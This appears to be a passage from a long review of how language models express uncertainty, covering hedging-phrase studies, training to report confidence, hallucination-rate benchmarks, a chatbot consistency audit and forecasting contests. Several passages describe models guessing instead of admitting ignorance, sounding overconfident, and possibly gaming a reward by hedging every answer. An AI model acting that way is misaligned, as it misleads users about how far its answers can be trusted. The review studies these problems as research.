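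The researchers tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of factual questions. They gave every level of confidence equal weight, so a model that never hedges scores 0.5. Without special instructions, none of the five models hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. We would expect this if raters and reward models penalize hedges, but the study couldn't show the cause because it didn't compare models before and after preference training.

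Asking the models to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, which Gemini Ultra reached on one question set. GPT-4 reached 0.63 when the prompt included examples, and every other score stayed below 0.6. Even 0.70 is unimpressive, because a model that hedged every answer with wording that readers take to mean 50% confidence would score 0.75. These models are now old, but later researchers have built on the measure.

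### Whether a hedging word keeps its meaning

The word "perhaps" can be useful even if a model uses it differently from people. If the model's answers with "perhaps" were right 80% of the time on every subject, users could learn that rate, or software could translate the word for them.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested seven models on seven datasets. They measured how often answers containing each phrase of confidence or doubt were correct on one part of a dataset, then used that accuracy as the phrase's confidence level on other questions. The average calibration error was 8 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset. On other datasets it was 18, slightly worse than the 17 points for percentages that the models stated themselves. The 8-point result makes the phrases look somewhat better by comparison than they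 should, because the researchers used known answers to set each phrase's confidence level but didn't adjust the percentages in the same way.

The accuracy of answers containing a given phrase mostly followed the difficulty of the questions, with a correlation of 0.76. The phrases' ranking by accuracy also varied between datasets. The average rank correlation was only 0.21, so a phrase that signaled relatively high accuracy on one dataset could signal low accuracy on another.

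Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, repeated the exercise with 13 mostly newer models and 11 datasets, but tied each phrase to the model's internal confidence instead of its accuracy. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on the same dataset and 0.26 on others. Most models seemed to rank phrases consistently across datasets, until the researchers removed answers with no hedge:

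| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Rank correlation, all answers | Rank correlation, hedged answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Readers can learn something about a model's confidence from whether it hedges, but usually much less from which hedge it uses. They still respond differently to different phrases. In the trivia experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on the AI 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% when it began "I'm quite sure it's".

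Larger models had smaller errors, but this may be partly because their phrases all mean nearly the same thing. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of only 0.12 on other datasets, and the standard deviation of confidence across its phrases was just 8% of the average. When Liu and Cohan told four models in the prompt that they had good insight into their own uncertainty, the phrases became harder to tell apart in all four.

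### Training a model to report its own doubt

Prompting has had limited success, so researchers have turned to training. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, reward a model for faithful confidence and also for knowing how faithful it has been. ("Metacognitive" refers to judging one's own thinking.) The method works as follows:

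1. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to put a confidence figure after each sentence.
2. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and repeated sampling provides an estimate of its internal confidence in every sentence.
3. The main reward is for figures that match this internal confidence. Further terms reward correct answers, calibration against the facts and the right format.
4. The model predicts what share of its figures match. If the prediction is P and the true share is F, its self-knowledge score is Z = 1 − (P − F)².
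5. When an answer is more faithful than the group's average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its learning signal by 1 + Z.
6. Another language model rewrites the figures as hedges that suit the audience.

Suppose an answer is more faithful than average and 80% of its figures match. If the model predicted 70%, Z is 0.99 and the signal nearly doubles. If it predicted 0%, Z is 0.36 and the signal grows by 36%.

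The researchers trained on 2,000 questions about often obscure people and works, then tested on ten datasets. Faithfulness here is a refined version of the score used by Yona and colleagues. The Brier score compares the model's internal confidence with the facts:

| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without the self-knowledge score | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
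| Llama 3.1 8B, full method | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B, before | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 8B, without the self-knowledge score | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B, full method | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 69% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 78% | 0.15 |

Rewriting the figures as hedges hardly changed faithfulness, which was 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen afterward. The hedges from both small models matched their internal confidence more faithfully than those from GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the researchers gave those two a prompt designed to improve their hedging.

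Faithfulness isn't enough on its own. Adding the self-knowledge score made Llama's figures more faithful, but its internal confidence became a worse guide to the truth. The method may also be fragile. Training used questions on which the model had rated its own hedging either very high or very low, and with randomly chosen questions instead, Qwen's accuracy fell to 23%.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, instead train models based on whether their answers are correct. In one version, the model states its confidence after answering and is trained with the reward from RLCR, the method of Damani and colleagues. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Stating 35.8% confidence for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.23, so the model learned to do more than lower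 all its confidence figures.

The other version works while the model is still reasoning. Whenever it is unsure of a fact, it can write a marker that means "uncertain", which software can use as a cue to look something up. The reward depends on the final answer and on whether the marker appeared:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If an answer has probability p of being right, its average reward is 5p − 2(1 − p) = 7p − 2 if unmarked and 3.5p if marked. Marking therefore gives a higher average reward when p is below about 57%. Unlike a reward for abstaining, this reward still gives the model a reason to attempt an answer. The model receives an extra penalty if it uses the marker more than twice.

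On six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that included a marker of doubt rose from 38% to 59% after training. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but most or all of that gain may come from formatting. Only 59% of responses ended with the required answer line before training, and nearly 100% did afterward. If every response without that line was counted as wrong, accuracy among the rest was about 30% before training and 28.5% after.

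Both versions were useful for deciding when to retrieve documents. Across five question sets, the untrained model got 25.9% of answers exactly right without retrieval and 28.4% when it always retrieved. The model trained to state confidence got 41.6% while retrieving for 48% of questions, and the one trained to use the marker got 40.9% while retrieving for 61%.

Training the model to state its confidence left its internal representations almost unchanged, which suggests that it already held much of the necessary information. Training it to use the marker changed the later layers considerably.

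### What readers believe and what they do

Better information inside a model helps readers only if the model conveys it to them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

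The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. Readers of the ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, not far above guessing. They also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

The researchers then varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. Readers were appropriately less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure". They were more confident in longer explanations, although the extra text didn't help them spot errors. Preference tuning can make answers longer and less accurate, as DPO for helpfulness did with the biographies in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, so it might lead readers to put more trust in less accurate answers.

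Steyvers and colleagues suggest two rival causes of the mismatch but tested neither. One is RLHF, because raters prefer long, detailed explanations. The other, which doesn't involve tuning, is that once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence narrowed the gap. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the confidence expressed in the explanation (low, medium or high) matched the level of the model's probability. Readers' judgments of the model improved, but their own final answers on the multiple-choice questions did not, because most lacked the knowledge to do better. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

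Expressing doubt can improve readers' decisions when they have other sources to check. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine that linked to its sources. When the system expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…"), people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers than when it expressed no doubt. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but…") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

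According to an exploratory analysis, people were more accurate because they followed fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still followed some. The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right. The hedges probably helped by making people more careful.

### Words or numbers

In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) review how people and language models express doubt, and argue that models should follow human usage more closely. People can rarely calculate exact probabilities, and a vague word conveys that the estimate is vague. "There's a 63% chance it was 1890" can suggest precision the model doesn't have, and some readers misunderstand percentages.

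The same review gives good reasons to express uncertainty in numbers. Studies have found that people use "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, and that they take it to mean a higher probability when it refers to deafness than to insomnia, even if the two are equally common. People tend to prefer giving uncertainty in words but receiving it in numbers. Where mistakes have serious consequences, as in medicine and intelligence analysis, speakers also prefer to use numbers. Numbers are also much easier to check against the facts.

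Copying human usage has another drawback, because people also hedge to be polite or to avoid blame. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different social roles. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty in words or numbers, or not at all. When a model played a citizen addressing a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. Calibration varied drastically between roles. Readers can't learn how much doubt a model's "perhaps" conveys if that depends partly on who is asking.

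The review recommends that models use similar words for similar levels of confidence instead of copying this inconsistency. It also recommends that they adapt to the user and explain why they are unsure. Its analysis suggests that preference tuning isn't the only obstacle, since emphatic phrases outnumbered hedges in three of the four instruction-tuning datasets it examined.

For factual questions, a short phrase with a rough number, such as "probably 1890 (about 70%)", seems the best compromise. The phrase is easy to read, and the number shows how much doubt it expresses. Training the number first and choosing the words afterward, as Liu, Caciularu and colleagues do, makes this practical if the number reflects factual accuracy as well as the model's own certainty.

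### Hedging every answer

A model could also avoid sounding overconfident by beginning every answer with "I think". This could even be well calibrated, but like giving the same confidence figure every time, it wouldn't show readers which answers to check.

The medical experiment suggests that even uninformative doubt can do some good by prompting people to check other sources, but it doesn't show that the effect would last. People who see the same warning on every answer must either check every answer, which removes much of the reason for asking an assistant, or learn to ignore the warning.

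Doubt is far more useful when it is selective. In one test, Guo, Gu and colleagues used a small classifier to decide whether to retrieve documents, based on the model's internal state around each "uncertain" marker. The classifier flagged 576 of the model's 653 wrong answers, and 83% of the answers it flagged were wrong.

To discourage blanket hedging, their reward subtracts 1.5 points from a correct answer that includes an uncertainty marker. Without this penalty, a model would never lose points by adding a marker to every answer.

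## Tests of deployed systems

Most of the training experiments used models much smaller than the leading assistants. Tests of the assistants measure what users get, although the testers can't see how the developers trained them. OpenAI's published guidelines provide a simple standard for judging the results, ranking a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. When OpenAI's latest models don't get a hard factual question right, they still guess more than half the time instead of declining to answer. Google's latest models guess far less often in such cases.

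### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, launched the AA-Omniscience test in November 2025. The test penalizes guessing, which the company said every other major test encouraged. At launch, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to its difficult questions.

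The current version, v1.1, dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. According to Artificial Analysis, each model answers every question once, without web search or other tools. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

The test produces two main figures. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which amounts to the one-point penalty that Kalai and colleagues discuss. The hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, is

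hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, which also include those it abstains on or answers only in part. It is not the share of all the model's answers that are wrong, because the formula leaves out correct answers. A model can therefore answer more questions correctly, make fewer errors and still have a higher rate. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 40. Its rate is 10/50, or 20%. Another gets 80 right, gets 8 wrong and abstains on 12. Its rate is 8/20, or 40%.

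The leading models' rates in autumn 2026 ranged from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports the figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra. The effort setting, in brackets, controls how much a model reasons before answering. The ranges and the figures marked "about" are calculated from the published figures.

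| Model (effort) | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 65–79% | 12–21% | 59% | 45–67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers many more questions correctly. The Gemini models get fewer questions right than the others, but the answers they do give are nearly always correct. Excluding partial answers, about 96% of Argon's answers are right, compared with 93% for Carbon, 87% for Fable 5.2 and 79% for Opus 5.5.

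The best model depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a one-point penalty, Fable 5.2 is well ahead. With a three-point penalty, it is about level with both Gemini models, and with a nine-point penalty, Argon scores highest. People might reasonably prefer Fable 5.2 when they can easily check an answer and Argon when they can't.

The hallucination rate alone is a poor target for developers. A model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the test, at 8%. Combining the rate with accuracy can also penalize a model for giving another right answer. Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. With 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions per 100 questions,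 Fable 5.2 earns 7.9 + 5 × (1 − 12/21) = 10.04 points. If it replaced one abstention with a right answer, it would earn 8.0 + 5 × (1 − 12/20) = 10.00. The net score doesn't have this flaw, since the same change would raise it from 67 to 68.

None of these figures measures calibration. Models don't have to state their confidence in the test, and its four marks don't distinguish "1890" from "probably 1890". The test also leaves out questions that are easy for most models, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% doesn't mean it gets anything like 59% of everyday questions wrong.

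### Different figures under the same name

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a much lower rate for Gemini 4 Carbon than the 11% in the table. The difference is probably due to the effort setting, since Artificial Analysis lists the model at 4% with medium effort and 11% with high effort. The 4.2% rate applies only to questions the model didn't answer correctly, although Voss describes the model as hallucinating 4.2% of the time. If the model answered at least 45% of all questions correctly, as the article implies, it gave wrong answers to no more than about 2% of them.

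The rate also depends on the version of the test. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon and 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the original questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) then removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or contained errors. On the new version, Argon's rate fell to 4% and GPT-6 Astra's to 50%. Faulty questions may have unfairly counted against Argon before, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation because the revision hardly affected GPT-6 Astra.

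Developers also publish hallucination rates. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's rate changed from 4.2% to 2% within about three hours. The rate for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers gave its best estimate of the available model's performance. Both of its figures for GPT-6 Astra are so far below Artificial Analysis' 50% that the two companies must be measuring different things. Readers can learn very little from a hallucination rate unless they know which questions the tester asked and what the number of errors was divided by.

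### What the spread says about training

Google's results show that a highly capable model doesn't have to guess often. In late 2025, its Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on the original version of AA-Omniscience. Less than a year later, Argon's rate on the same version was 15%. Argon answered fewer questions correctly (50%) than its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (55%), or GPT-6 Astra (63%). But its net score of 42 was almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's 43 because it made so few errors.

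The pattern resembles the TruthRL experiments, in which a reward that ranked abstention above errors removed most of a small model's wrong answers and few of its right ones. Google may have used a similar reward, preference data that favored honest abstention, examples of abstention in SFT, or instructions given to the model at run time. The leading developers don't disclose their training recipes in enough detail for outsiders to tell, so nobody can attribute the rates in the table to RLHF or DPO alone. That would require testing the same model before and after preference tuning, as researchers did with Tülu 3.

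Some of the spread may have little to do with training. Carbon's rate nearly triples when the effort setting goes from medium to high. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly found that letting a model reason for longer didn't make it abstain more, and sometimes made it abstain less. The table compares some models at maximum effort with others at high effort, the highest setting Argon has, so it doesn't show how the models would compare with the same amount of reasoning.

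Across successive OpenAI models, guessing hasn't consistently risen or fallen with knowledge. GPT-6.1 Sol got 8 percentage points more questions right than GPT-6 Sol, and its hallucination rate was 54%, down from 60%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). Among the larger Astra models, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the same version of the test. GPT-6.2 Astra may not give more wrong answers overall, because the rate only covers questions the model didn't get right. If the share of right answers rose from 63% to 70%, for example, the share of wrong answers would fall from 18.5% to 17.7%.

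These results only loosely fit the argument that tests reward guessing. OpenAI researchers made that argument in 2025, and a well-known ranking has since begun to penalize wrong answers. But when the company's models don't answer a question correctly, they still usually guess rather than decline to answer. Developers may care more about other tests, or their users may prefer a guess.

### The same questions every day

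Models answer each AA-Omniscience question only once, so the benchmark can't measure consistency. Full Fact, the British fact-checking charity, has a benchmark that does. According to *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the charity puts the same questions to leading models every day and records the responses. The benchmark's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks of testing and 22 questions, from simple factual queries to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

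Fact checkers marked the answers by hand on five criteria:

- factuality: whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly
- transparency: whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty, cites good sources and separates fact from opinion
- timeliness: whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognizes when its knowledge may be out of date
- consistency: whether it gives materially the same answer over time and across wordings
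- civic responsibility: whether answers on matters important to democracy are balanced and avoid amplifying misinformation

The chatbots were accurate and reliable on many questions, and none repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive subjects. They were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. More often, they presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations.

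That last fault is a kind of overconfidence that confidence scores could easily miss. England charges many adults for prescriptions, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland provide them free. A chatbot that gives the English charge as the rule for the whole UK could be justifiably confident of the figure but would mislead a reader in Glasgow. Preference tuning could encourage such answers, since raters tend to favor plain statements over qualified ones. Pretraining could also be responsible, because England has more people and its rules probably appear in more text.

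Consistency and timeliness can also conflict. If the government changes a benefit payment halfway through the ten weeks, a chatbot should change its answer that day, and one that gives the same figure throughout is consistent but wrong half the time. A test over time therefore has to compare each day's answer with the facts on that day, and count a change as a fault only if the facts stayed the same.

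If a deployed system answers a question wrongly one day and correctly the next, the change could come from random sampling, a different web page or a new model. Developers can replace a model quickly, as when GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol after a week, so a ten-week study may test several models under the same product name.

An audit by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, of 12,600 responses from six commercial chatbots to questions about current news shows how retrieval can cause an error. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, which a BBC Hindi article put at 7%. One chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language industry website that gave the widely repeated figure of 10–12%. The answer was fairly faithful to that source, so better calibration to the chatbot's own memory would not have helped.

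The chatbots also used very different sources. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The audit attributes this mainly to website access rules and licensing agreements. Two assistants trained in exactly the same way could therefore answer the same question differently.

To find out why a chatbot's answers change from day to day, testers could ask each question several times a day, both with and without web search, and save the pages that the chatbot cites. The repeated questions would measure ordinary variation. If the answers changed between days only when search was on, the retrieved pages would be the likely cause. A lasting change with search off would point to the model or its instructions.

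Testers also need to know which product they are testing. In an earlier trial, Full Fact used developer interfaces because it couldn't tell which versions people were using in the apps. It tested three named Gemini models but didn't specify versions of ChatGPT 5 or Grok 4. The models made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. Full Fact also quotes a reply that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the claims. Both results could be correct, since the website may have used a different model, different instructions or different search results.

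Other tests of chatbots on public affairs have had worse results. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error. When Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% of the election answers failed. The result depends heavily on what counts as a failure, so these figures aren't comparable with Full Fact's findings.

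### Missing calibration figures

Full Fact checks whether chatbots communicate uncertainty, but not whether they are right 70% of the time when they sound 70% sure. Developers could more easily measure this, but they seldom publish the result. In their September 2026 review, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figure for any of the nine model families they covered.

They present this as an illustration, not a complete survey. It leaves out GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 but covers several open models, including Qwen3 and OLMo 3, whose developers disclose much more than most companies do. Commercial secrecy therefore can't be the only reason calibration figures are missing. Their absence also doesn't show that the models are badly calibrated, since developers may have measured calibration privately or not at all.

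Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute the lack of calibration scores in these reports to convention. Calculating a score requires only a confidence figure and a judgment of whether each answer is right, and most of the tests in these reports already provide that judgment. They want leaderboards to include a calibration column and reviewers to treat missing calibration scores as a flaw, much like missing basic training settings.

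Artificial Analysis could report calibration error with little change to one of its own tests, HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions. It uses the standard prompt, which includes a request for a confidence score with every answer, so it already collects the data needed to calculate calibration error for every model it tests. However, its method for the test is to report only the percentage of correct answers, overall and for each half of the question set.

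A column like that would cover stated confidence on hard exam questions, so a model could do well on it and still sound too sure in ordinary conversation. But it would let outsiders compare successive models on the same measure, which they can't do now from the developers' reports.

### Forecasting, where probabilities count

Forecasting contests score the probabilities that entrants assign to future events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, scores both people and AI systems with a proper scoring rule, so an entrant who assigns 95% to every event soon falls behind.

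*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. This is effectively a tie, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good. The professionals had led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals each outscored every bot in summer 2026.

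de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a similar change. De Neufville, a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, now thinks they are close. In late August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to both people and bots. The Forecasting Research Institute had announced in July that AI systems were probably level with skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark.

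These results suggest that language models can still produce useful probabilities after tuning. They fit the evidence that tuned models keep much of their information about uncertainty even when their raw confidence is too high. But a contest score, like the Brier score, combines calibration with knowledge of the subject, so a very well-informed bot could do well even if it were only fairly well calibrated.

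The best bots are also atypical. A team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question below the professionals. Bots typically add software that searches for news, prompts a model with the same question several times and combines its estimates, and some builders do this much better than others. An ordinary assistant asked when the Forth Bridge opened does none of this extra work and usually gives no probability.
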